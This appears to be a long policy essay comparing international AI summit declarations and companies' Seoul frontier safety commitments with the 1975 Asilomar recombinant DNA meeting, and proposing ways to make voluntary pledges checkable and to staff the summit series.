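The United States declined to explain why it did not sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The closest it came was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, quotes him as saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, but the statement contained no regulation. CSIS's *France's AI Action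 Summit* is more specific, reporting that American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral institutions and its references to inclusivity and diversity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the role of the diversity language as widely speculated, and it remains unconfirmed.

RUSI adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley text but are not on the official list for this one, though a missing name may only mean that a government ran out of time. Some sources count 57 countries and others 58 because the French presidency's press copy numbers 58 but lists Estonia twice, while the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia.

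France could hardly have rewritten the statement to bring the two governments back, because the EU's members had approved the wording days earlier. A host that wants a particular government to sign has to find out during drafting which phrases would prevent that, then decide whether the signature matters more than those phrases.

### Ninety countries in New Delhi

A year later both governments signed, as did China and Russia. India released the text a day late to get more signatories. "We are just trying to maximise the number," Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told reporters. He had more than 70 signatories by then and hoped to pass 80, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*.

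Press totals changed as countries joined, so the official list is the safest source. Its 92 entries are 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues count the two organisations twice, giving 92 countries plus the EU and the Fund.

Compared with Paris, the list gained 39 countries and lost seven: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Among the 39, only the United States and Britain have companies that lead in frontier AI. The others add to the summit's standing, and many had never joined an AI declaration before, but their joining doesn't change how anyone builds the most capable models.

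Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The words "risk" and "frontier" are also gone from the New Delhi text. It leaves out human rights, gender equality, the UN dialogue and the UN panel, all of which the Paris signatories had mentioned. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found largely aspirational language taken from earlier UN resolutions in the New Delhi text.

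These omissions fit the reported American objections well. The American delegation could reject global governance in its speech and sign the text without contradiction, because the text proposed none. China conceded a little more, since its delegation had come to argue for multilateral governance and signed a text that did not mention the UN.

The British signature is the hardest to explain, because the reasons Britain gave for refusing the Paris text apply to the New Delhi text too. It found the Paris text too thin on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text has less on governance and two vague sentences on security. Britain may have changed its mind about what declarations are for, or it may have seen less reason to stay out once the United States had joined.

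It is unclear how much India gave up to get a longer list of signatories, because a host that had chosen development as its subject might never have wanted a text on frontier risks. Any bargaining over the text happened early. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, is almost word for word the same as the final version. The extra day in New Delhi added signatories but didn't change the wording.

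Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told AFP that such wide support, especially from the United States, showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell was more positive, saying the most important thing was that there were any commitments at all. Based on the signature calculation above, Kak is closer to the truth about the declaration. If a government that rejects global governance and one that campaigns for it can both sign the same text without changing any policy, each learns almost nothing from the other's signature.

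India could have kept its long list of signatories and still produced something firmer on safety by adding a second text for those willing to sign it. It did this for access to AI with its Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which only 25 countries and organisations endorsed and which the main declaration took note of. Britain did the same for testing at Bletchley. The drawback is that important countries may not sign the second text. In Seoul, China did not sign the ministers' text, the one that set a deadline.

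### Asilomar, 1975

People who want scientists to write rules for AI often cite a February 1975 meeting on genetic engineering at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Its participants agreed on rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms and growing them in bacteria, and laboratories then followed those rules.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object that the bacteria might escape, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference about an easy method that he and Stanley Cohen had found for putting genes into bacteria. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the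 dangers, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year. Nobody could enforce the pause, but laboratories in many countries seem to have kept to it.

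So the meeting had to decide under what conditions the work could start again. Berg organised it with David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer. Three working groups wrote papers beforehand, one on animal viruses, one on the DNA of higher organisms and one on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. The plasmid group's 35-page paper sorted experiments into six classes by danger and proposed precautions for each.

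About 150 people came, roughly a third of them from outside the United States, including a Soviet group. Most were molecular biologists who used the technique or hoped to. A few lawyers, some company scientists and more than a dozen journalists also attended. The journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the end. Hardly anyone represented the technicians who would handle the bacteria or the people who lived near the laboratories. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter arguing that biologists should not be left to regulate themselves. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda.

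The participants argued for three days. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without new rules. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that guidelines would become law. Brenner helped to break the deadlock by pressing for biological containment, which meant weakening the bacteria so they would die outside the laboratory. On the last evening, the lawyers explained that a technician who fell ill could sue, and that courts and regulators would set standards if scientists didn't. By most accounts, this alarmed the participants more than anything the biologists had said.

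The participants agreed that containment should match the estimated risk, and they described four levels. For minimal risk, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and keep food out of the room. At the top level, they needed airlocks, lower air pressure inside than outside, and showers on the way out. Weakened bacteria added a second barrier for the more dangerous work. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the deadliest microbes, would have to wait.

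The five organisers wrote the statement through the last night, finished at about five in the morning and handed out copies a few hours later. Participants insisted on voting and did so by show of hands. Only a handful opposed the final text, including Watson and Lederberg.

An NIH advisory committee met in San Francisco the next day and adopted the conference's recommendations as interim rules for the researchers it funded. Turning them into permanent guidelines took another 16 months. Biologists complained that the committee's July 1975 draft was laxer than the Asilomar statement, and the committee produced a stricter version in December. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing in February 1976, where outsiders could finally object, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

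By the four-question test, the Asilomar statement answered "who" and "what" well, since any researcher could look up an experiment and find the precautions, and its rules applied at once. But it gave others no way to know whether researchers complied. NIH supplied one by requiring universities to set up safety committees and making grants conditional on compliance. Martin Cline, a California doctor, lost federal funding for treating two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval.

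The guidelines might well have come without the meeting, because NIH had set up its committee in October 1974. The meeting probably contributed the graded scheme of precautions and the consent of those who had to follow it. Their consent mattered because nobody could inspect every laboratory. Biologists soon came to think they had overestimated the danger, and from the late 1970s NIH relaxed the rules step by step. Graded precautions are easy to loosen as evidence comes in, and starting strict delayed the field by perhaps a year or two, which weakens the critics' argument that the later relaxation shows the whole affair was an overreaction.

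### Conditions that AI lacks

The pause may have mattered most. In 1975 the scientists could not resume their experiments until they had agreed on something, so even Watson had a reason to want the meeting to produce a text. If an AI summit ends without agreement, however, every developer carries on as before, so those who dislike rules can avoid them by waiting.

The rules also had force because most of the researchers at Asilomar relied on government grants, and one agency funded a large share of the American work. Private investors fund frontier AI, so a government that wanted similar power would have to get it through licences, procurement contracts or control over advanced chips.

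There was some commercial pressure in 1975, but it was weak. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, in the middle of the pause. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first company built on the technique, in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. The guidelines did not bind companies, but companies mostly chose to follow them. If the conference had taken place five years later, many more participants would have had shares to protect.

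The recombinant DNA field was also small, so 150 people could include most of those who mattered. AI has far more researchers, but only a dozen or so companies train frontier models, fewer than the number of laboratories that could do recombinant DNA work by 1976. Getting them all into one room is easy enough, but the researchers who attend cannot make commitments for their companies, whereas Berg could cancel his own experiment.

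The biologists also knew what containment meant, because they had decades of practice with dangerous germs. Airlocks work whether or not anyone understands the microbe behind them. Even so, the crippled bacteria took longer than Brenner's supporters expected, and NIH did not certify a very weak strain until late 1976. AI developers have their own graded schemes but no common levels that every laboratory uses, and a model, unlike a bacterium, can look for a way out.

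The Asilomar agreement could not constrain a secret state weapons programme, and an agreement on AI would have the same limit. While Soviet biologists attended the conference, their government was starting a secret programme to make weapons with the technique under discussion. The organisers had left weapons off the agenda, but no text from the meeting could have constrained that programme, because NIH's power over biologists in California came from its grants, which gave it no power over a ministry in Moscow.

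### The Asilomar AI principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico meeting two years earlier, took more than 100 AI researchers, economists, lawyers and executives to Asilomar, the California conference centre where scientists had agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1975. The institute chose the site deliberately and aimed to finish with an agreed text.

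The drafting was more systematic than in 1975. The institute's staff collected recommendations from existing reports on AI, condensed them into a list, and asked the participants to comment before they arrived. Small groups at the meeting rewrote the entries, and everyone voted on the revised versions. The organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of the participants supported.

A 90% approval threshold favours less specific principles. Suppose a draft principle specifies who should do what, by when, and how others will know, and 95% of voters accept each of these four parts, with acceptance of one part independent of the others. Only 0.95⁴, or 81%, would accept the whole principle, so it would fail. Without the deadline and the means of checking, 0.95², or just over 90%, would accept it, and it would pass. Real voters who dislike a deadline probably dislike inspection too, so the effect would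 be smaller, but in the same direction.

For example, one of the principles reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." This identifies who should act but only partly specifies what they should do. Another called for strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves, without defining strict control. By contrast, Berg's colleagues could specify the laboratory, the microbe and the kind of door.

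Thousands of people signed the Asilomar AI Principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk. California's legislature passed a resolution supporting them in 2018. Companies, governments and professional bodies wrote dozens of other ethical codes for AI in those years, and no regulator or funder made anything conditional on the Asilomar principles. People have mainly used them as agreed wording to quote. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Asilomar meeting, quoted them in an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

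No leading AI developer paused training in response to the 2023 letter. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had asked for a similar pause, but its signatories were about to do the experiments themselves, and they stopped their own work first. Most of the 2023 signatories had no model to stop training. Musk, who had signed both the Asilomar AI Principles and the 2023 letter, founded a new AI company that year.

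## Following up on commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, had a deadline, unlike the Asilomar AI principles. Several outside groups have checked which companies met it, making the commitments the best-documented test so far of whether companies do what they promise at an AI safety meeting.

### The Seoul promises and their deadline

Sixteen companies signed at the start. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China).

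They all accepted the same text, which the UK government published. Each company would

- assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before release;
- set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- say how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not;
- give people inside the company responsibility for this work and the resources to do it;
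- tell the public how it was carrying out the promises, except where that would increase the risks or reveal commercial secrets.

To demonstrate all this, each company would publish a safety framework (a policy on how it handles severe risks) "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". It could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

The Paris summit was a sensible deadline. It was almost nine months away, long enough to write a policy, and the governments that had received the promises would be there, along with hundreds of journalists. But Britain and South Korea had collected the promises, and France, the host, wanted to talk about other things. Three days before the summit opened, the UK government added new signatories to its page on the commitments but did not record which of the existing ones had published anything.

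### Who published a framework

Outsiders kept that record instead. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the companies that have published safety policies. An early 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11, including xAI, which had only a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 as of December 2025, out of 20 companies that had signed by then. This seems to be the latest full count.

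The table sorts the 20 by when they first published. An asterisk marks the four that joined after the Seoul summit.

| First published a framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Between Seoul and the end of the Paris summit | Naver, Magic*, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) |
| After the Paris summit | Nvidia* |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
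| Nothing by December 2025 | Mistral, Zhipu, Technology Innovation Institute, Inflection, 01.AI*, Minimax* |

Of the original 16 companies, ten had published frameworks by the deadline, counting xAI's draft, and none of the other six seems to have done so by the end of 2025. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Inflection has a better reason than the others for not publishing, because the commitments apply only to companies with frontier models, and Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit.

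### What the frameworks were worth

Publishing a document was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies as the Paris summit opened. It found that ten had not fully met the commitment, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−.

METR's comparison allows a simpler check. The companies had promised to set thresholds and be willing to stop, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three. This check is slightly stricter than the Seoul text, which also allowed companies to define thresholds in terms of something other than capabilities.

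The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the gap with known methods. They did especially badly at looking for risks nobody had yet thought of, and every one scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause.

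These percentages need careful interpretation. The criteria come from SaferAI, the organisation where most of the reviewers work, and a young industry will compare poorly with one that has had decades of accidents to learn from. The reviewers also scored what the documents promise, and a company may behave better or worse than its document promises.

The frameworks have also changed since, sometimes for the worse. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, but seven outside experts, including Trager and Stuart Russell, do the grading.

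It is debatable whether these changes break the Seoul promise, since companies may revise their approach if they explain why. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which does look like a breach. *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, published the day the promises fell due, describes a different problem. Some of the new policies let the company abandon its safeguards if others were doing worse, and the Seoul text contains no such exception.

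### How much of this was due to Seoul

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published four days before the summit opened, perhaps with the summit in mind, but it cannot have been responding to the Paris deadline. The UK government acknowledged at the time that some developers might already have frameworks, saying they would publish them "unless they have already done so". These three companies, which needed the commitment least, now hold the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's index.

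The Seoul text also included shorter pledges on outside testing, protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated images. Nine of the 16 companies had already made these pledges to the White House in 2023.

That leaves 13 original signatories that had no framework when they signed. Seven of them published one by the deadline, and six of those did so in early February 2025, within days of the summit. Companies that had been planning to publish anyway would probably have done so at different times over the year. The clustering is therefore good evidence that the deadline affected when they published, and it may well have affected whether companies such as Amazon and G42 published at all. The deadline had no visible effect on the three Chinese signatories, which published no more than DeepSeek, a company that did not sign.

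Since mid-2025, legal requirements have made it harder to isolate the effect of the Seoul promise. The EU's AI Act puts obligations on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as one. Five American and British developers published fuller frameworks in the first half of 2026, but the Future of Life Institute links these to the approaching legal deadlines, and little of the credit belongs to the Seoul promise.

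Mistral ignored the Seoul deadline but signed the European code, so the AI Office may receive a framework that the public never sees. The Seoul summit may also have contributed indirectly to the laws, because by 2025 legislators could require something that a dozen companies were already doing. In METR's comparison of passages from the California law, the European code and the companies' own policies, the main ideas match closely. But the earliest of those policies came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and lawmakers could have copied them without a summit.

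### New Delhi and the White House accord

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 commit companies to much less. The 13 companies include global developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam and Soket, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. They promised to share findings on how people use AI, which is meant to help governments make policy on jobs and other matters, according to PTI's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Neither this promise nor their promise about testing in neglected languages concerns severe risks.

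Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of this kind in 2025, so a leading developer could meet the first promise by carrying on as before. Better testing in Hindi or Swahili would be a bigger and worthwhile change. Ten months later, nobody seems to have published a review of what the 13 companies have done, and no group keeps a public tracker like the ones for Seoul.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an American document, not an international one, but it has the same form. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in Seoul, are not among the six. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop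 them from hacking other systems, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. Trump's idea was that companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Competitors have a motive to expose one another, but each also has something to hide. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that this may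 raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's task force on AI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new dates. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

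This supports holding second meetings, because a follow-up nine weeks after the signing turned good intentions into commitments that journalists can check on New Year's Day. The dates may still be weak evidence of the accord's effect. Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor, so the companies had probably started already. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

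### The parts of a follow-up system

A follow-up system needs a public list of commitments, a named owner for each, a reporting date, an independent assessor, and an occasion when someone raises the failures. Neither Seoul nor the accord has all of these.

| Part | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Public list | Text and signatories; outsiders track progress | Text and signatories |
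| Named owner | Each company assigns roles, but need not say to whom | An internal team at each company; Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force |
| Reporting date | One, the Paris summit | Two for setting up, none for the auditors' findings |
| Independent assessor | None appointed | An auditor that the company hires |
| Occasion | The Paris summit, with no announced review | Board meetings behind closed doors |

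The list should show the exact words of each promise and whether it has been met, partly met or missed, or is not yet due. It should also record what each signatory was already doing when it signed. A short questionnaire can collect this information at the time, but it is almost impossible to reconstruct later. The host can publish the list, although a standing secretariat would be better placed to keep it up to date when the host changes.

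The owner of a commitment should be a person with a job title, because nobody can hold a whole company to account face to face. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company a score of zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. For a joint promise, such as the Seoul ministers' promise to develop thresholds, one government has to volunteer to write the first draft.

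Reports should be due well before the meeting. The Seoul commitments set the Paris summit as the deadline, and several companies published that same week. The Midas Project's grades appeared only as the summit opened, so delegates had little time to use them. A deadline in early December would have given reviewers two months. Companies should also report every year, because a company can publish a good framework and weaken it later.

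Company reports are more useful when they all answer the same questions. Under the G7's Hiroshima process, participating companies complete a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Of the six companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that are based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have submitted reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral have not.

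Choosing the assessor is difficult because people with access to a company's systems usually depend on its goodwill or money, while independent reviewers mostly have to rely on what it publishes. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A reasonable compromise is an auditor that the company pays and somebody else selects. The assessor should also publish the scoring criteria when the companies make the promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* had to turn eight vague commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators two years later, and any company that scored badly could reply that it had never agreed to those indicators. The paper recommends that future commitments specify what evidence is enough to show they have been met, and that companies publish a report after six months.

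A list of missed promises on a website is easy to ignore, so the chair of the next summit could spend half an hour going through it and ask each owner for an explanation and a new date. Hosts will be reluctant to embarrass guests, particularly companies they hope will invest. The session is easier to hold if the original commitment includes it, because the chair is then following a rule instead of choosing to confront guests. A host with a different agenda, as France had, could still drop the session, but would have to do so openly.

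### Making a vague pledge checkable

The Seoul signatories promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect their unreleased model weights. Companies did worst on a similar promise to the White House. The 16 that signed it averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. Some may have had good security without disclosing it, which is a reason to write the pledge differently.

The table rewrites the pledge in steps. For each version, it gives one way a company could do almost nothing and still claim success.

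| Version | What a company could still do |
|---|---|
| We will invest in protecting model weights | Spend what it already spends |
| We will limit who can copy the weights of our most capable model | Limit it to 3,000 employees |
| No more than 50 people will be able to copy them | Get there in 2035 |
| No more than 50 people will be able to copy them by 1 March 2027 | Say that it has, with no evidence |
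| The same, and an outside security firm will check | Hire a friendly firm and keep a bad result secret |

A version that blocks all of these might read: "By 1 March 2027, no more than 50 people will be able to copy the full weights of our most capable model. Our chief security officer is responsible. A firm chosen by the summit's host will inspect our access records, and by 1 May it will publish whether we met the limit. The host will announce the results at the Geneva summit in June."

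The number 50 is an example, and security specialists would have to choose the actual figure. Publishing "met" or "not met" reveals little to thieves, and the firm can send the details to the company's home government, as the Seoul text already allows. Only companies that train frontier models should make the promise. One flaw in the White House commitments was that the promise to guard model weights covered companies that mostly don't develop models.

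The new version is also narrower than the old one. A company could cut its list to 50 people and still neglect its defenses against outside hackers, whereas a general promise to invest in security at least covers everything. The firm could reduce this problem by trying to steal a dummy copy of the weights. A short set of checkable promises will still miss something, so the general sentence is worth keeping as a statement of purpose, with the specific promises under it.

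### How researchers score the G7 and G20

Summits have made promises for decades, and research groups at the University of Toronto have followed those of the G7 and the G20 for much of that time. After each summit they pick a selection of the most important commitments, often around 20 out of several hundred. They then look at what each member did before the next summit and give it +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. They convert the average into a percentage:

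compliance = (average score + 1) × 50

Compliance scores run from −1 to +1 and are converted to percentages, so an average of 0.5 becomes 75%. A country that half-kept every promise would get 50%, which sounds worse than it is. The long-run averages are roughly 77% for the G7 and 71% for the G20, so governments appear to keep most of what they promise at summits.

The same method gives the Seoul companies an average of 0.375 (6 ÷ 16), or 69% compliance, if the ten original signatories that published by the deadline get +1, IBM and Samsung get 0 and the remaining four get −1. The result depends heavily on what counts as keeping the promise. Using a stricter reading at almost the same date, The Midas Project found that six of the same companies had fulfilled every part, gave six an F and placed four in between. Those results give an average of 0, or 50% compliance.

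### Promising what one already meant to do

High scores like these may not mean much. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the classic argument in their 1996 paper *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that states obey most treaties without punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his colleagues replied that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deep agreement makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a stronger penalty. Good compliance with shallow agreements is therefore not evidence that states would comply with deep ones.

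In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a penalty just above 2 was enough to make a developer take the precaution if it was certain its rival would too. If the precaution is more demanding and skipping it brings a payoff of 16 instead of 12, the penalty has to exceed 6. If a meeting can't impose any penalty, developers will comply only with precautions they gain nothing by skipping.

Unclear wording or a lack of money and skill may explain why a small ministry struggles to meet a reporting deadline, but they hardly explain why a company worth billions of dollars cannot write a policy document in nine months. Defenders of treaties usually reply that many breaches have these causes, and that better drafting and assistance can fix them.

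Ronald Mitchell's 1994 study of oil tankers is a better reply. Governments had limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and crews widely ignored the limits because nobody could see the discharges. Later rules required owners to fit equipment, such as separate tanks for ballast water, that prevented much of the pollution. Nearly all of them complied, although the equipment was expensive and some of it brought them no profit. The same industry obeyed one rule and ignored another, so the explanation cannot be that only willing owners took part. Inspectors could see the equipment, and ports could detain a ship that lacked it. This supports writing promises that outsiders can check, but it also partly supports Downs and his colleagues, since the threat of detention was a penalty.

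Economists and political scientists have had the same argument about monetary rules. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade were less likely to impose such restrictions later. Jana von Stein answered in 2005 that these countries were different before they accepted the rule, which explained most of the apparent effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar beforehand and still found an effect. So good compliance can be largely, but not entirely, due to which countries choose to accept a rule.

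A promise to do what one already intends can also be useful later, if it makes backing out embarrassing. The evidence from AI companies is discouraging. They mostly kept the easy part of the Seoul commitments, which was to publish a document. They also committed to stop if they could not make a model safe, but as competition grew, four of the leading developers loosened their pledges to do so. Embarrassment was evidently too small a penalty, as Downs and his colleagues would have predicted.

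## Hosts, secretariats and the spacing of meetings

Promises made at one AI summit get little attention at the next, partly because the series has no permanent staff. Each new host decides how much of the earlier work to continue, depending on what it hopes to gain.

### What hosts want

A host pays for much of a summit and expects something in return. Britain under Sunak wanted a leading role in writing the rules for frontier AI. France used the Paris summit to announce about €109 billion of AI investment in France, and India's summit drew even larger pledges. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the 2027 Geneva summit, told a business forum that the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026).

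These aims tend to push safety aside, because the host keeps the prestige and the investment but gets only a small share of the benefit from safer AI. Suppose a strong agreement on testing frontier models would be worth 1,000 to the world, of which the host country would get 10. An investment fair would bring the host 20, mostly money that would otherwise have gone to another country. A host that considers only itself will choose the fair. It could try to do both, but the two compete for the same staff and ministers' time.

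In this example, a country that got a quarter of the benefit would gain 250 from the agreement and choose it. That is an argument for holding summits in the United States or China. But Velasco and colleagues, in their Oxford memo on the series, prefer neutral venues so that all the major AI powers will come.

### Choosing the next host

The memo compares four ways to choose a host.

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback | Where it exists |
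|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | Everyone knows the order years ahead | The turn may come to a country that isn't ready | G7 |
| Bidding, with a vote | Hosts have the money and want the job | Rich countries have an edge, and the vote can cause ill feeling | UN climate conferences |
| Regional turns | More of the world gets to host | Regions differ in resources and interests | G20, UN climate conferences |
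| Joint hosting | Two countries share the cost and the knowledge | They may disagree and get stuck | Seoul summit |

Velasco and colleagues recommend that hosting rotate among regions and that countries in the region bid for each turn. Only members of the proposed core group could bid and vote. All but two of the 16 suggested members are in Europe, Asia or the Pacific, and none is in Africa or Latin America, so no country could bid when either region's turn came. Their memo recommends rotation only "when feasible", so in practice hosting would alternate between Europe and Asia.

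The series already does this without a rule. Its hosts from 2023 to 2028 are Britain, South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. A better rule would allow any government that has endorsed a summit declaration to bid, and let the core group choose. Kenya or Brazil could then host.

A fixed rotation suits the G7, where each member hosts every seven years. In a group of 16 with yearly summits, a country might wait until the 2040s to host, and by then the list of leading AI countries will have changed.

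Joint hosting has the best record so far, though the record is short. Britain started the series and then co-chaired the Seoul summit, which produced the most specific promises. France and India also co-chaired the Paris summit, but nobody there reviewed the Seoul promises. Pairing a new host with the previous one would help more than joint hosting alone, because the government that collected the promises would still be co-chairing when they fell due.

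In practice, hosts have volunteered. In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced the government's intention to host. The Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported the following January that preparations were complete and that a final decision would come at the New Delhi summit. The Swiss president announced the decision there in February. Neither the Swiss nor the Indian government published criteria for the choice.

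### A staff for the summits

A host can run a summit with its own officials and pass its files to the next host. The G7 works this way, and the G20 adds a troika, in which the past, present and next hosts plan together. This costs little and leaves the host free, but records get lost. A troika also covers only three summits. If the AI summits had used one, the troika preparing India's summit would have been France, India and Switzerland, none of which had collected the promises made in Seoul.

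At the other extreme is a permanent office with its own budget, such as the staff of the UN or of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Such an office best preserves knowledge from past meetings and can follow up on promises without favouring the host. Governments would first have to negotiate its powers and funding, and its location, since the country that houses it may influence it. The OECD would be an obvious place for the office, but China isn't a member and might not trust the organisation.

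Usually governments sign a treaty first, and the treaty's staff then organise the meetings, as with the UN climate conferences. The AI summits began without a treaty, so governments would be adding an institution to existing meetings. This lets them find out what staff they need before paying for any, but negotiating the institution may be harder later, when more countries are involved.

Velasco and colleagues favour a small team that stays from one summit to the next, alongside officials whom each host appoints. They cite the OECD's support for the G20 as an example, though they admit it is controversial. They do not estimate the cost of any option. If each person cost CHF 200,000 a year, including travel, a team of six would cost CHF 1.2 million a year, or CHF 75,000 for each of 16 members, which is trivial for any of them. The obstacle is political, because a team that keeps the list of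 promises will sometimes embarrass the governments that pay for it.

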